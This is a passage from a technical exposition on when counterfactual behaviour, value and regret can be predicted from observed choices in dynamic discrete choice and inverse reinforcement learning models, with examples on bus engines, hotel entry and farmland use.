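In the robot example, the changes to the two commands have to match closely. Suppose "stay" starts to move the robot with probability a from room 1 and b from room 2. Behaviour is then the same under every reward in the set only if "switch" moves the robot with probability 0.5 + 1.5a + 0.5b from room 1 and 0.5 + 0.5a + 1.5b from room 2. Wear and tear is unlikely to change the commands in this way.

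A change in dynamics qualifies if the agent's actions don't affect the next state either before or after the change, because A_a and A'_a are then both the identity matrix. For example, suppose a shopper picks a brand of coffee each week and the choice doesn't affect next week's prices. Prices can become more volatile without changing how the shopper chooses at any given set of prices. Kalouptsidi and colleagues observe that predictions need fewer restrictions in such static problems than in dynamic ones.

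Norets and Tang measure how badly a prediction can fail when the agent has two actions. Suppose the analyst's assumed values for r_J are off by e, a column vector with one entry per state. The prediction under P' is right only if (A_a − A'_a)e = 0. An error that is the same in every state never affects the prediction. If the old and new transition matrices are drawn independently from continuous distributions, then with probability one every other error does. Any two rewards in the identified set that differ by more than a constant then imply different behaviour under P'.

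Small, local changes to the dynamics require less information from outside the data. If the new dynamics change the consequences of only one action in one state, and the reference action works as before, then A_a − A'_a has rank one. The analyst then needs only one outside number, the difference in average V between the old and new destinations. For the diverted bridge traffic, this is the difference in V between the hillside street and the riverside street.

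Choices in a particular state may be predictable even when the criterion fails. In Rust's model of bus engines, keeping an engine that is in the lowest mileage bracket leads to the same future as replacing it. The choice there depends only on today's rewards and shocks, so Norets and Tang conclude that a change in how fast mileage builds up doesn't affect it.

### Not knowing even the direction

The dimension count relied on every transition having positive probability. This is not true in the bus depot, where a kept engine is always old the next month and a replaced one is always new. Under the new dynamics, let c be the probability that a kept new engine becomes old, and d the probability that a kept old engine becomes new. The criterion then requires that replacing a new engine lead to another new one with probability 1.1 − 0.1c + 0.9d. This exceeds one unless c = 1 and d = 0, which are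 the current values, so no change in the depot's dynamics meets the criterion.

Norets and Tang's example of an intervention that analysts might want to study is a change of bus routes. Suppose the depot moves to gentler routes, and a new engine that the manager keeps is still new the next month half of the time. The manager used to replace 10 per cent of new engines and 50 per cent of old ones. If the true reward is the plausible one, in which old engines cost more to run and every replacement costs the same, the manager will now replace 7 per cent of new engines and 64 per cent of old ones. But if keeping any engine is worth zero and the manager enjoys replacing old ones, the figures are 11 and 44 per cent.

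On gentler routes, a replacement engine lasts longer. A manager who dislikes running old engines therefore gets more from each replacement, and replaces old engines more often. A manager who enjoys replacing old engines has to wait longer after each replacement for the next chance to do it, and so replaces them less often. The observer can't tell from the old choices whether gentler routes will raise or lower the replacement rate for old engines.

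Economists have run into the same problem with land prices. A hotel chain, for example, must buy land to enter a town and can sell it on leaving. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki report that researchers who estimate models of these decisions most often set the resale value, or scrap value, to zero. They show that the estimated fixed cost of operating then equals the true fixed cost plus today's scrap value, minus the discounted scrap value the firm expects next period. The last term is an average the researcher has computed under the old behaviour of land prices.

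Suppose a hotel's true fixed cost is 10 a year, it could sell its land for 80, the discount factor is 0.95 and nobody expects prices to change. The estimated fixed cost is 10 + 80 − 76 = 14. The extra 4 is the cost of waiting a year for the sale. If buyers then come to expect land prices to rise by 5 per cent a year, the correct figure falls to 10 + 80 − 79.8 = 10.2, because the hotel gains by keeping the land. A model that keeps using 14 will predict too many closures. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki conclude that choices don't identify the effect of a change in how land prices move. In their numerical examples, ignoring this can reverse the sign of an estimated effect.

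### Regret is zero or unbounded

After the roadworks, the navigation app's wrong prediction did little or no harm to the driver who dislikes the riverside street. But the identified set also contains a driver who values the bridge at +9 and the riverside street at −11. On the old map, the bridge route was worth 9 − 0.9 × 11 = −0.9 to this driver, who therefore crossed on the same 29 per cent of mornings. After the diversion, this driver loses 9 per trip by staying off the bridge. Another driver in the set values the bridge at −9.9 and the riverside street at +10, and now loses 9.9 per trip by crossing the bridge. If the app hedges by using each road half the time, these two drivers lose 4.5 and 4.95 per trip respectively.

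We can make these tastes as strong as we like, as long as they cancel on the old map. The same reasoning applies to any change of dynamics that fails the criterion. If P and P' have different shaping spaces, neither space contains the other, because they have the same dimension. So there is some function f(s,a) that is a shaping term under P but not under P'.

Under P', the discounted total of f must depend on the policy for at least one starting state. Suppose it didn't, and let W(s) be the total that every policy collects from s. Taking any action a in s and then following any policy would also collect W(s), so f(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P'(s'|s,a) W(s') = W(s). But then f would be a shaping term under P', with W as its potential.

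For any policy an engineer might deploy under P', there is another policy that collects a different total of f from some starting state. Suppose it collects more, by an amount δ. If r is in the identified set, so are r + kf and r − kf for every positive k, because f is shaping under P. If the true reward is r + kf, the deployed policy's regret is at least kδ minus a constant that doesn't depend on k, so the regret grows without limit as k increases. If the other policy collects less of f, the same argument works with r − kf. Entropy bonuses don't change this result, because their discounted total is bounded.

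With an unrestricted reward, worst-case regret is therefore either zero or unbounded, depending on whether P and P' have the same shaping space. This holds however the engineer chooses the policy, whether by copying the old behaviour, solving for the best policy under one reward in the set or mixing several policies. The argument also applies to a perfectly optimal expert, since adding shaping terms to the reward does not change that expert's behaviour either.

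In the robot example with the wiring fault, suppose the engineer trains the robot on the sunlight reward, but the true reward is the sunlight reward plus k times the shaping term that turns it into the switching reward. If k is at least 1, a robot that starts in room 2 loses 2k − 2/3. The loss is 4/3 when the switching reward is the true one (k = 1) and more than 199 when k is 100.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the regret between a learned and a true reward from above and below. For agents with an entropy bonus, both bounds are proportional to the squared distance between the two rewards after removing any difference that is shaping under the target law. The lower bound implies that transfer is exact only if the rewards differ by a shaping term of the target law. They keep the regret finite by limiting how large rewards can be. Such limits also allow weaker guarantees for targets that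 fail the criterion.

A driver is unlikely to love a bridge and hate the street behind it by amounts that happen to cancel on the current map, but we infer this from what we know about drivers, not from the record of choices. An engineer who wants a finite guarantee has to put some of that knowledge into the model. Even where the criterion holds, it covers only a particular target known in advance, and it is not enough to prepare for targets not yet known.

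### When outcomes carry their own reward

Skalse and Abate prove in their Theorem 52 that transfer to different dynamics always fails, whereas the criterion above allows a small family of exceptions. The results are compatible because Skalse and Abate let the reward r(s,a,s') depend on the next state.

Suppose that action a in state s leads to some state z with probability P(z|s,a) in training and a different probability P'(z|s,a) in the target. We can change the reward for this action by adding 1 − P(z|s,a) if the agent arrives in z and subtracting P(z|s,a) if it arrives anywhere else. The change averages to zero in training, so the agent's choices there stay the same. In the target it averages to P'(z|s,a) − P(z|s,a), which is a bonus or penalty for taking a in s. If another action is available in s, the change can't be a shaping term. A policy that always takes the other action collects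 a total of zero from the change, whatever the starting state. Shaping would give every policy that same total, but a policy that takes a in s collects a nonzero total when it starts there. Multiplying the change by ever larger positive or negative numbers again makes the worst-case regret unbounded.

The robot with slipping wheels and a stronger motor passed the test when its reward depended only on the room and the command. Suppose its reward also includes −2 for the jolt of entering room 2 after a "switch" and +2 for spinning its wheels when the command fails. In training, "switch" works half the time, so these terms cancel on average and the robot's choices stay the same. Once "switch" always works, every attempt to leave room 1 incurs the full −2. This far outweighs the advantage of 1/3 that "switch" had, so a robot that takes the best action will now choose "stay" in room 1.

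We can also derive this result from the criterion by enlarging the state to include the previous state and action. A reward for how the last action turned out is then a reward for being in a particular state. The change that averaged to zero becomes a shaping term under the training dynamics, because its expected value one step ahead is zero. Under any other dynamics, what remains is the single-action bonus we have just seen, which isn't shaping. So if the agent has at least two actions in every state, the training law is the only target that satisfies the criterion in the enlarged model.

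Whether the exceptions exist therefore depends on what the analyst assumes the agent can care about. Writing the reward as r(s,a) assumes that an action's average reward stays the same when its consequences change. This is true for the driver who dislikes the drawbridge itself, but not for the one who minds only the delay. An analyst who relies on one of the exceptions is making an assumption about the agent that the observed choices can't test.

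## Which other interventions can be predicted without knowing the reward?

New dynamics are only one way an agent's situation can change. A regulator may tax or ban an action, an engineer may add a safety penalty to a learned reward, and an economist may ask how a firm would behave with another firm's costs. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all of these interventions, alone or combined with new dynamics.

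### One condition for every intervention

An intervention changes the agent's reward by a known rule, such as "subtract 1 for each replacement" or "raise this cost by 10 per cent". The analyst can only apply the rule to the estimated reward, which differs from the true one by an unknown shaping term. After the intervention, the two rewards differ by what the rule turns that term into. They imply the same behaviour exactly when this difference is a shaping term under the new dynamics. The new behaviour is therefore identified if and only if the rule turns every shaping term of the old dynamics into a shaping term of the new ones.

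Most rules that economists use are affine, which means that r' = Hr + g for a known matrix H and a list g of known amounts. Split H into blocks H_ab, where H_ab gives the weight of action b's old reward in action a's new reward. A shaping term assigns some w to the reference action J and A_b w to any other action b, so the condition is

Σ_b H_ab A_b = A'_a Σ_b H_Jb A_b for every action a,

with A_J equal to the identity matrix. If each action's new reward depends only on its own old reward, this becomes H_aa A_a = A'_a H_JJ. If H is the identity, it becomes A_a = A'_a, the criterion for a change of dynamics alone.

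The condition doesn't depend on the known amounts g or the distribution of the shocks, so a known change in that distribution doesn't prevent a prediction. For rules that are not affine, the matrix of derivatives replaces H, and the condition must hold at every reward in the identified set. Few such rules satisfy this requirement. The analyst can always check the condition using only the transition probabilities and the rule.

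The table shows the percentages of new and old engines that the bus depot manager replaces after various interventions, under two of the rewards that fit the manager's choices. In one, old engines cost 2.20 a month to run and any replacement costs 3.65. In the other, keeping any engine is worth zero and the manager enjoys replacing old ones.

| Intervention | Old engines cost more to run | Keeping is worth zero |
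|---|---|---|
| None | 10 and 50 | 10 and 50 |
| Penalty of 1 for each replacement | 5 and 32 | 5 and 32 |
| All rewards doubled | 2 and 58 | 2 and 58 |
| Ban on replacing new engines | 0 and 48 | 0 and 48 |
| Reward for replacing multiplied by 1.1 | 8 and 43 | 8 and 51 |
| Discount factor cut to zero | 3 and 19 | 16 and 63 |

### Penalties, scaling and bans

Subtracting the same known penalty from two candidate rewards doesn't change the difference between them. An engineer who has learned a reward from demonstrations can therefore add a penalty for an unsafe action and get the same policy from any reward in the identified set, as long as the dynamics stay the same.

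The engineer doesn't even need to estimate a reward. The identified set always contains log π(a|s), which on its own only reproduces the old behaviour. If we add a known bonus g(s,a) to it, an agent that chooses actions with probabilities q and receives the usual entropy bonus collects on average

Σ_a q(a|s) [ g(s,a) − log( q(a|s) / π(a|s) ) ]

in state s. The part with the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new choices depart from the old ones. So the engineer can copy the observed policy and then look for the policy that best trades off the bonus against departures from the copy. For the depot, this calculation gives the 5 and 32 per cent in the table.

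The analyst must be able to state the penalty in the units of the shocks before estimating the model. A fine of 100 dollars isn't enough unless the analyst knows how much a dollar matters to the agent relative to the shocks. The analyst can learn this from past choices if some sum of money that the agent cared about varied in the data.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also preserves shaping terms. It has the same effect on behaviour as shrinking the shocks, or lowering the entropy weight in IRL, which an engineer might do to get a less erratic version of the demonstrator. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that if the actions and states stay the same, the only affine changes to the reward that are predictable under every transition law are known additions, multiplication by one common factor, and shifts in the overall level. For any other change, the analyst has to check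 the condition against the dynamics.

The effect of removing an action is also predictable if the other actions work as before. Deleting one action's entries from a shaping term leaves a shaping term for the remaining actions. An engineer can therefore predict how a robot will behave when one of its commands is disabled, or forbidden in certain states, without knowing which reward in the set is true. Economists have used their models to ask what patients would do if they couldn't switch medicines, and what politicians would do if they couldn't take private jobs after leaving Congress.

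Banning an action sometimes also removes states. For example, if the state records the agent's last action, no agent can be in the state that follows a banned action. The prediction may then depend on which states the agent moves to instead. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that behaviour is still identified if the state consists of the last action and variables outside the agent's control, as in many models of firms entering a market.

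### Percentages, borrowed rewards and new options

Suppose mechanics' wages rise and replacing an engine becomes 10 per cent more expensive. If every replacement costs 3.65, the increase acts as a tax of 0.36 and the manager replaces fewer old engines. But under the reward that makes keeping an engine worth zero, replacing an old engine has a positive payoff. Multiplying the replacement payoffs by 1.1 is then partly a subsidy, and it leads to more replacements.

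Rust's original study of bus engines varied the replacement cost to trace out a demand curve for new engines. Rust assumed that a replacement costs the same at every mileage and fixed the level of the running costs, which together determined the reward. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that assumptions like these are needed to identify the demand curve if the replacement cost changes by a percentage, but not if it rises by a known amount.

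The effect of a percentage change in rewards is predictable only if all actions in a state have the same factor. A factor that varies between states can still cause problems. A shaping term gives two actions in one state different amounts only because they lead to different next states. If the analyst scales these amounts in one state but not elsewhere, they no longer match the differences in value between the next states. A state can therefore have its own factor only if the agent's choice there has no effect on what comes next. Groups of states that never lead into one another can also have separate factors. For example, the analyst could double all rewards at one depot and leave them unchanged at another if the two never exchange buses.

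Economists also replace one group's reward with another's, for example to estimate how much of a wage gap between groups is explained by differences in preferences. If the groups face different dynamics, this is a transfer problem. Giving group 1 the whole reward of group 2 makes group 1 behave as group 2 would under group 1's dynamics. We can predict this behaviour only if the matrices A_a are the same for both groups. An engineer who learns a reward from a human and installs it in a robot with a different body faces the same problem.

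The effect of replacing one group's reward for a single action with another group's can never be predicted without further assumptions, even if the groups face identical dynamics. Each group's estimated reward contains its own unknown shaping term, and the new reward combines parts of both estimates. So an engineer can't combine a human's reward for walking with a robot's reward for standing still, each learned from separate demonstrations, and expect the result to be meaningful.

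It is hard to predict whether an agent will take a new action, even if the action's reward is known. Suppose the depot can now overhaul an old engine at a known cost of 2, and an overhaul makes the engine new half of the time. Whether the manager will do this depends on how much more a new engine is worth than an old one, and the observed choices don't reveal that. The response is predictable if the new action is a mixture of old ones, such as a coin toss between keeping and replacing the engine, so that its reward and transition probabilities are averages of theirs. It remains predictable if a known bonus is added to the average reward.

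Analysts who change the discount factor, for instance to see how consumers would behave if they ignored the future, need the same condition as for new dynamics. The matrix A_a with discount factor γ must equal the one with the new factor γ'. Let D = P_a − P_J, so that

A_a = I − γD(I − γP_J)^(-1).

Setting this equal to the same expression with γ' and multiplying both sides by (I − γP_J)(I − γ'P_J) leaves γD = γ'D after the common terms cancel. Since γ and γ' differ, D must be zero, which means the agent's actions have no effect on the next state. The effect of a new discount factor is therefore never identified when actions do affect the next state.

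If old engines cost more to run under the true reward, a depot manager who ignores the future replaces 19 per cent of them, because the manager used to replace engines largely for the sake of later months. If the true reward instead makes keeping an engine worth zero, the manager replaces 63 per cent, because replacing an old engine brings an immediate reward and postponing it no longer has any advantage. An engineer who learns a reward with γ = 0.9 and then trains a robot on it with γ = 0.99 faces the same ambiguity, even if the robot works in the environment where the engineer collected the demonstrations.

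### What the agent controls and what it doesn't

The results so far allow the reward to take any value in any state. In applied work, economists usually assume more, and a common assumption makes many changes of dynamics predictable. They split the state into a part k that the agent's actions affect and a part w that they don't. For a bicycle courier, k might be the courier's position and tiredness, and w the weather and the number of orders. The two parts evolve separately, so

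P(k',w'|k,w,a) = P(k'|k,a) P(w'|w).

The reward also has two parts. The first, r_0(k,a), is unknown and depends only on the controlled state and the action. The second is a quantity the analyst can measure, such as the courier's pay on a busy day, multiplied by an unknown weight. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that choices identify the weight if w takes at least three values and varies enough to change the expected future pay from each action. Even then, r_0 remains ambiguous.

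Any two rewards that fit the courier's choices now differ by a shaping term that depends only on k and a. The function V behind it must also depend only on k, so the expected V at the next state involves P(k'|k,a) but not P(w'|w). The term is therefore unchanged, and still a shaping term, when the pattern of weather or orders changes. So the analyst can predict how the courier will respond if orders become more erratic. An electric bicycle alters P(k'|k,a), because it changes how far the courier gets and how tiring the ride is. The response to it is identified only if the new dynamics of k satisfy the criterion A_a = A'_a, with both matrices computed for k alone.

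The analyst can also predict the effect of a change in measured pay, because the weight on pay is known and the change adds a known amount to the reward. Kalouptsidi and colleagues conclude that most published predictions about new dynamics, such as how more volatile demand affects concrete makers, are identified if the assumed form of the reward is correct.

Even if the agent has no influence over the variable whose dynamics change, its response may be impossible to predict without knowing the reward. The hotel chain doesn't control land prices, but the unknown part of its reward depends on them, so the split doesn't help to predict how the chain will respond when prices start to move differently.

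### A firm that enters and leaves a market

To see how large the errors can be, Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulate a firm whose true costs they set themselves. In each period the firm decides whether to be active. Before fixed costs, an established firm earns 13.5 when demand is high, 6 when it is medium and 0.17 when it is low. The firm pays 9 to enter and a fixed cost of 5.5 in each later period of activity, and it receives a scrap value of 10 when it leaves. The discount factor is 0.95.

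The analyst in this exercise knows the firm's choice probabilities, its earnings and the demand process exactly, so there is no sampling error. The analyst must still assume a value for one of the costs to settle on one reward. Analysts usually set the scrap value to zero, but Aguirregabiria and Suzuki list several studies that set the fixed cost to zero instead.

Setting the scrap value to zero lowers the estimated entry cost to 9 − 0.95 × 10 = −0.5, as if someone paid the firm to enter, and raises the estimated fixed cost to 6. Setting the fixed cost to zero instead makes being active look better by 5.5 in every period, which is worth 5.5/0.05 = 110 if it continues forever. The estimated scrap value then has to rise to 10 + 110 = 120, and the estimated entry cost to 9 + 0.95 × 110 = 113.5. Both estimated models reproduce the firm's choices exactly.

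The next table shows how much each of four interventions changes the value of a firm that is outside the market when demand is high.

| Intervention | True costs | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy of 0.9 for each entry | 5.42 | 5.42 | 5.42 |
| Entry cost cut by 10 per cent | 5.42 | −0.29 | 88.3 |
| All demand levels equally likely next period | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
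| Entry cost replaced by another market's | 19.8 | 6.7 | 482.9 |

The fixed subsidy is a known bonus, so all three models predict the same behaviour. When demand is low, the probability of entry rises from 73 to 80 per cent. The probability that an established firm stays when demand is medium falls from 81 to 70 per cent, because coming back is now cheaper.

Cutting the true entry cost by 10 per cent is the same policy, since 10 per cent of 9 is 0.9. But an analyst who has set the scrap value to zero takes 10 per cent of −0.5, which turns the subsidy into a tax of 0.05. The predicted result is slightly less entry and a loss for the firm. For an analyst who has set the fixed cost to zero, 10 per cent of the entry cost is 11.35. In that model the firm enters in almost every period when it is outside the market. Under medium demand it stays in the market with a probability of only 0.4 per cent,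 because leaving allows it to enter again and collect another subsidy.

The last row of the table has a similar explanation. In the other market, entry truly costs 6, so the switch saves the firm 3 each time it enters. The estimated saving is 1.1 if the scrap value is set to zero and 50.5 if the fixed cost is set to zero. The sizes of these errors depend on the costs that Kalouptsidi and colleagues chose. But whatever those costs are, fixing one recurring cost at the wrong level distorts the estimated one-off costs by many times the error if the firm is patient.

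Under the new demand process, next period's demand no longer depends on today's. The three models agree again because the firm doesn't control demand and its unknown costs don't depend on demand. They all predict that a firm outside the market will enter with a probability of 87 per cent. This probability is the same at every level of current demand because an entering firm earns nothing until the next period, and today's demand no longer helps to predict demand in that period.

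This agreement depends on the assumption that the three costs are the same at every level of demand. The observed choices can provide evidence against this assumption, but not against the choice of which cost to set to zero. The model has to fit six choice probabilities, one for each combination of activity and demand, with three costs, one of which can be set arbitrarily. In an earlier study of shipping, Kalouptsidi found from ship prices that scrap values vary dramatically from state to state. An analyst who assumed a constant scrap value there could make confident but wrong predictions about new demand conditions.

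The firm in the exercise also has no rivals. When firms respond to one another, the game may have several equilibria, so even a known reward may not yield a single prediction. Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, address this problem by computing the whole set of possible predictions.

### Crops and fertiliser on American farmland

In the farmland study by Kalouptsidi and colleagues, landowners decide each year whether to plant crops on a field. The controlled part of the state is the number of years since the field last had crops, recorded as zero, one, or at least two. The uncontrolled part includes crop prices and government policy. The measured part of the reward is the return on crops or pasture, and the unknown part is the costs of switching between uses.

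Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021, *Supplement to “Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models”*) estimate the choice probabilities from satellite-based records of 848,384 fields, taken from a grid with points 840 metres apart. They use 24,643 land sales to measure the value of a field. The discount factor is 0.95. Owners of cropland plant crops again about 85 per cent of the time. After one year without crops, between 27 and 43 per cent of fields return to crops, depending on the year. After two or more years, only 1.6 per cent do.

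Kalouptsidi and colleagues tested and rejected Scott's assumption that not planting has no cost or benefit beyond the measured return on pasture. Their estimate uses resale prices instead. Prices are in dollars and V is in units of the shocks, so they convert between the two with the estimated weight on returns, which makes one shock unit worth $734 an acre. They use only as much of the price data as they need to replace Scott's assumption, so the two estimates differ only in what the observed choices cannot determine.

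The restricted model implies that planting costs 722 dollars an acre if the field had crops last year and 2,584 dollars if it lay idle for one year. This is implausible, because a year of rest usually helps the soil. Without the higher cost, the model could not explain why owners plant less often after an idle year. With resale prices, the planting costs are 1,229 and 1,119 dollars, and taking a field out of crops costs a further 2,380 dollars, perhaps because the owner has to prepare it for hay or pasture.

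Both models predict the same response to a permanent 10 per cent rise in crop returns. The long-run elasticity is 0.57, so cropland eventually grows by nearly 6 per cent. The models agree because returns belong to the measured part of the reward, so the rise amounts to a known bonus. But the estimate could still be wrong. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice Estimation of Agricultural Land Use*, Scott found an elasticity of 0.3 with a model that allows for unobserved differences between fields. Kalouptsidi and colleagues attribute most of the gap, which is not statistically significant, to their different sample and to leaving out such differences. Both of their models leave these differences out, so comparing the two can't reveal the resulting error.

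For a tax on fertiliser, the restricted model predicts that cropland will grow by 32 per cent, while the model with resale prices predicts that it will shrink by 16 per cent. Soil recovers nutrients when a field lies idle, so the researchers use the saving from an idle year as a stand-in for fertiliser costs, and model the tax as a rise in the cost of replanting equal to 10 per cent of that saving. In the model with resale prices, the average saving is 110 dollars an acre, so the tax is 11 dollars. In the restricted model, an idle year adds 1,862 dollars to the cost of planting, so the saving is negative and the tax becomes a subsidy of 186 dollars. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, but the researchers' explanation and the direction of both results fit the version described here.)

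The predicted fall is uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the cost of planting is 804 to 2,700 dollars after a year of crops and 284 to 4,020 dollars after an idle year. The researchers give no margin of error for either prediction about the tax. The comparison is therefore better evidence that Scott's restriction matters than that a fertiliser tax would reduce cropland.

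## When must the reward be known up to a constant?

A depot planning new bus routes can check that one change against the old dynamics. A car maker that learns a reward from test drivers and installs it in next year's models can't, because it doesn't yet know how those cars will handle or where people will drive them. The reward has to work under many transition laws, most of which nobody has specified. In their later paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ask whether a reward learned from one car in one city could be used to train another car in another city.

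### The rule for several targets

Two rewards that fit the data equally well imply the same choices under a target law exactly when their difference is a shaping term of that law. A learned reward therefore transfers exactly to every target law on a list if and only if every such difference is a shaping term of every law on the list. More evidence about the agent makes this condition easier to meet because it leaves fewer differences, while more targets make it harder because fewer shaping terms are common to all of them.

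Even an infinite list of new dynamics may not require the reward to be known up to a constant. In the bicycle courier example, the remaining differences between candidate rewards are shaping terms under every law that changes only the weather or the flow of orders. The same reward therefore works for all weather patterns, even though we don't know how much the courier minds being tired.

Unrelated targets leave no such room. Suppose a function is a shaping term under P' with potential V and also under P'' with potential W. Then (I − γP'_a)V = (I − γP''_a)W for every action a. These are S·A equations in 2S unknowns, so with two or more actions there are at least as many equations as unknowns. Constant functions always solve them. To show that there need be no other solution, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement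 Learning*, construct a pair of laws on a row of states. Under P', action 1 stays put and action 2 moves one state to the right, or stays put at the end of the row. Under P'' the two actions swap roles. If D is the matrix for moving right, the equations are

(1 − γ)V = (I − γD)W and (I − γD)V = (1 − γ)W.

Adding the equations gives ((2 − γ)I − γD)(V − W) = 0. The matrix in front is invertible because γ < 2 − γ, so V = W. The first equation then reduces to V = DV, so each state has the same V as its neighbour on the right, and V is constant.

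Almost every pair of laws behaves like this one. Two laws share more than the constants only if certain determinants, polynomials in the transition probabilities, are all zero. At least one of these determinants is nonzero for the pair above, and a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero. Therefore, with probability one, two laws drawn independently from continuous distributions share only the constants. Cao and colleagues had seen this in experiments with randomly generated laws, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that pairs sharing only the constants exist arbitrarily close to any given pair.

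A reward that has to serve two unrelated targets must therefore be known up to a constant, whatever evidence it comes from. If the evidence consists of choices under the training law, one unrelated target is enough to require this. Those choices determine the reward up to shaping terms of the training law, so the training law takes the place of the second target.

### Why a small neighbourhood is enough

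Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a theorem about agents with an entropy bonus, or any similar bonus that makes them give every action a positive probability. The agents may also face safety limits, which cap the discounted total of some cost. The theorem covers all environments that combine a transition law in a neighbourhood of the training law with any level of the safety limits. The rewards in the identified set imply the same behaviour in all these environments if and only if they differ from the true reward by constants.

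Their later paper states the result for any full-dimensional set of laws. A set is full-dimensional if it contains some law and every law close enough to it, so each of the S(S−1)A free probabilities can vary a little independently of the others. The robot in two rooms has four free probabilities, one for each command in each room. If all four can vary independently by a thousandth, the set is full-dimensional.

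One direction of the theorem is immediate because constants never change behaviour. The other direction requires two laws in the neighbourhood that share only constants. To construct them, the proof starts from any two laws there and moves each a small fraction of the way towards one of the laws in the row example. A determinant that is nonzero at the laws in the row example is a polynomial in the fraction moved, so it has only finitely many zeros, and an arbitrarily small step can avoid them.

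For agents without safety limits, a shorter argument needs changes to only one action in one state. Let i be a state to which this action sometimes leads. For any other state j, there is a target that moves a small probability ε from i to j for this action and leaves everything else unchanged. In that target, a shaping term of the training law with potential V leaves a remainder of γε(V(j) − V(i)) on that one action. A bonus on a single action isn't a shaping term if the agent has another action available in that state, so the two rewards agree only if V(j) = V(i). Repeating this for each j takes S − 1 targets, all of which change the same action in the same state, and shows that V must be constant.

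This argument doesn't depend on the size of ε, because a softmax agent responds to any change in reward, however small. Suppose the robot's "switch" command starts to work 60 per cent of the time instead of 50, while "stay" remains reliable. A robot that likes sunlight will choose "switch" in room 1 more often, 59.3 per cent of the time instead of 58.3. Under the switching reward the figure falls to 57.7 per cent, so the two rewards predict small changes in opposite directions.

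How much the engineer must know about the reward depends more on which transitions can change than on how many. If "stay" is always reliable and only the two probabilities for "switch" vary, the set of targets has two dimensions out of four, but the engineer still needs the reward up to a constant, as with a full-dimensional set. The matched changes to both commands that leave behaviour the same also form a two-dimensional set, but they require no knowledge beyond the original choices.

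The theorem includes the safety limits because they create another ambiguity. In an example by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, an agent repeatedly chooses between an option worth 0 and an option worth 2, but may take the better one at most 75 per cent of the time. Without the limit it would take the better one 88 per cent of the time, so it stays at the limit. An observer who knows about the limit can infer only that the better option is worth at least log 3 ≈ 1.1 more than the other, since any larger advantage would produce the same behaviour. That observer can predict only that the agent will not choose the better option less often if the limit is lifted. An observer who ignores the limit will infer an advantage of exactly 1.1 and wrongly predict that lifting it will change nothing.

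With more than one state, choices in one environment never identify an unrestricted reward up to a constant. The developer therefore has to add assumptions about the reward or observe the same agent in other environments whose dynamics differ enough.

### Rewards that depend on the next state

The phrase "up to a constant" applies to rewards of the form r(s,a). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their theorem doesn't extend immediately to rewards of the form r(s,a,s'). Adding W(s) − γW(s') to such a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged under every transition law, by the 1999 theorem on potential shaping.

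The argument with small changes shows that nothing else is harmless throughout a full-dimensional set. Let g(s,a,s') be the difference between two rewards that imply the same behaviour under every law in the set. Under a law in the interior of the set, the average of g is a shaping term with some potential W. Now vary the transitions of one action in one state and leave the rest alone. The potential can't change, because the other actions still fix it, so

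Σ_s' P'(s'|s,a) [ g(s,a,s') + γW(s') ] = W(s)

for every small change in the probabilities. An average stays the same under all such changes only if all its terms are equal. Hence g(s,a,s') = W(s) − γW(s'). If the reward depends only on s and a, the right-hand side can't vary with s', so W is constant and we are back at the theorem.

A developer who allows for such rewards therefore still has some freedom, but has to find out much more, such as whether the driver dislikes the drawbridge or the delay.

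### Changes in value

Anyone deciding whether to change the environment at all needs to know how the change would affect the agent's value. No real change in the dynamics meets the two conditions that Kalouptsidi and colleagues give for predicting this effect. But those conditions are only sufficient, so the effect might still be predictable. They also prove a lemma that gives a necessary and sufficient condition, but we can settle the question more directly when only the dynamics change.

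Take a reward r in the identified set, with values V under the training law P and V' under the target law P'. Add the shaping term with potential φ, which gives another reward in the set. Its values under P are V + φ. If the data identified the change in value, its values under P' would have to be V' + φ, so that the difference remained V' − V. Putting this into the recursion for P' gives

φ(s) + log Σ_a exp( Q'(s,a) + γ Σ_s' [P'(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a)] φ(s') ),

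where Q' belongs to the original reward under P'. This has to equal φ(s) + V'(s), so the logarithm must equal V'(s) for every φ. But if P' and P differ for some action in state s, we can choose φ to make that action's extra term as large as we like, and the logarithm grows with it. The two laws must therefore be identical. With an unrestricted reward, the choices never identify how a change in dynamics alone affects value.

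The extra term is the leftover, γ(P'_a − P_a)φ. Predicting behaviour requires it to be a shaping term of the target law, but predicting the change in value requires it to be zero. For the courier, it is zero when only the weather changes, because φ doesn't depend on the weather.

If behaviour is predictable but the change in value is not, the new dynamics must alter every action in at least one state. When every state has an unchanged action, those actions fix the potential, so any leftover that is a shaping term must be zero. Knowing the reward up to a constant c is always enough to predict the change in value, because c adds c/(1−γ) to the value under both the old and new dynamics.

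### Regret within the new environment

Regret requires less information because it compares two policies under the same transition law. If the choices identify behaviour under P', any two rewards in the identified set differ by a shaping term of P', which cancels when we subtract one policy's total reward from another's.

If we count the entropy bonus, we can even calculate the regret without choosing a reward. Let π' be the optimal softmax policy under P' and q any other policy. Since log π'(a|s) = Q'(s,a) − V'(s), what the agent receives for taking a under q is

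r(s,a) − log q(a|s) = V'(s) − γ Σ_s' P'(s'|s,a) V'(s') − log( q(a|s) / π'(a|s) ).

In the discounted sum over time, the terms in V' cancel except for the value of the starting state. The last logarithm, averaged under q, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from π'. The regret is therefore the expected discounted sum of these divergences over the states that q visits, and it depends only on the two policies and the dynamics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general version for other bonuses. For the riverside-averse driver after the diversion, the regret is the divergence of a 29–71 split from an even one, which is the 0.09 we found earlier.

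The robot with slipping wheels and a stronger motor behaves the same under both rewards, and it illustrates the difference between regret and a change in value. The table gives values without shocks or entropy bonuses for a robot that starts in room 1.

| | Sunlight reward | Switching reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy, before the change | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Best policy, after the change | 8/9 | 5/9 |
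| Always "stay", after the change | 1/3 | 0 |
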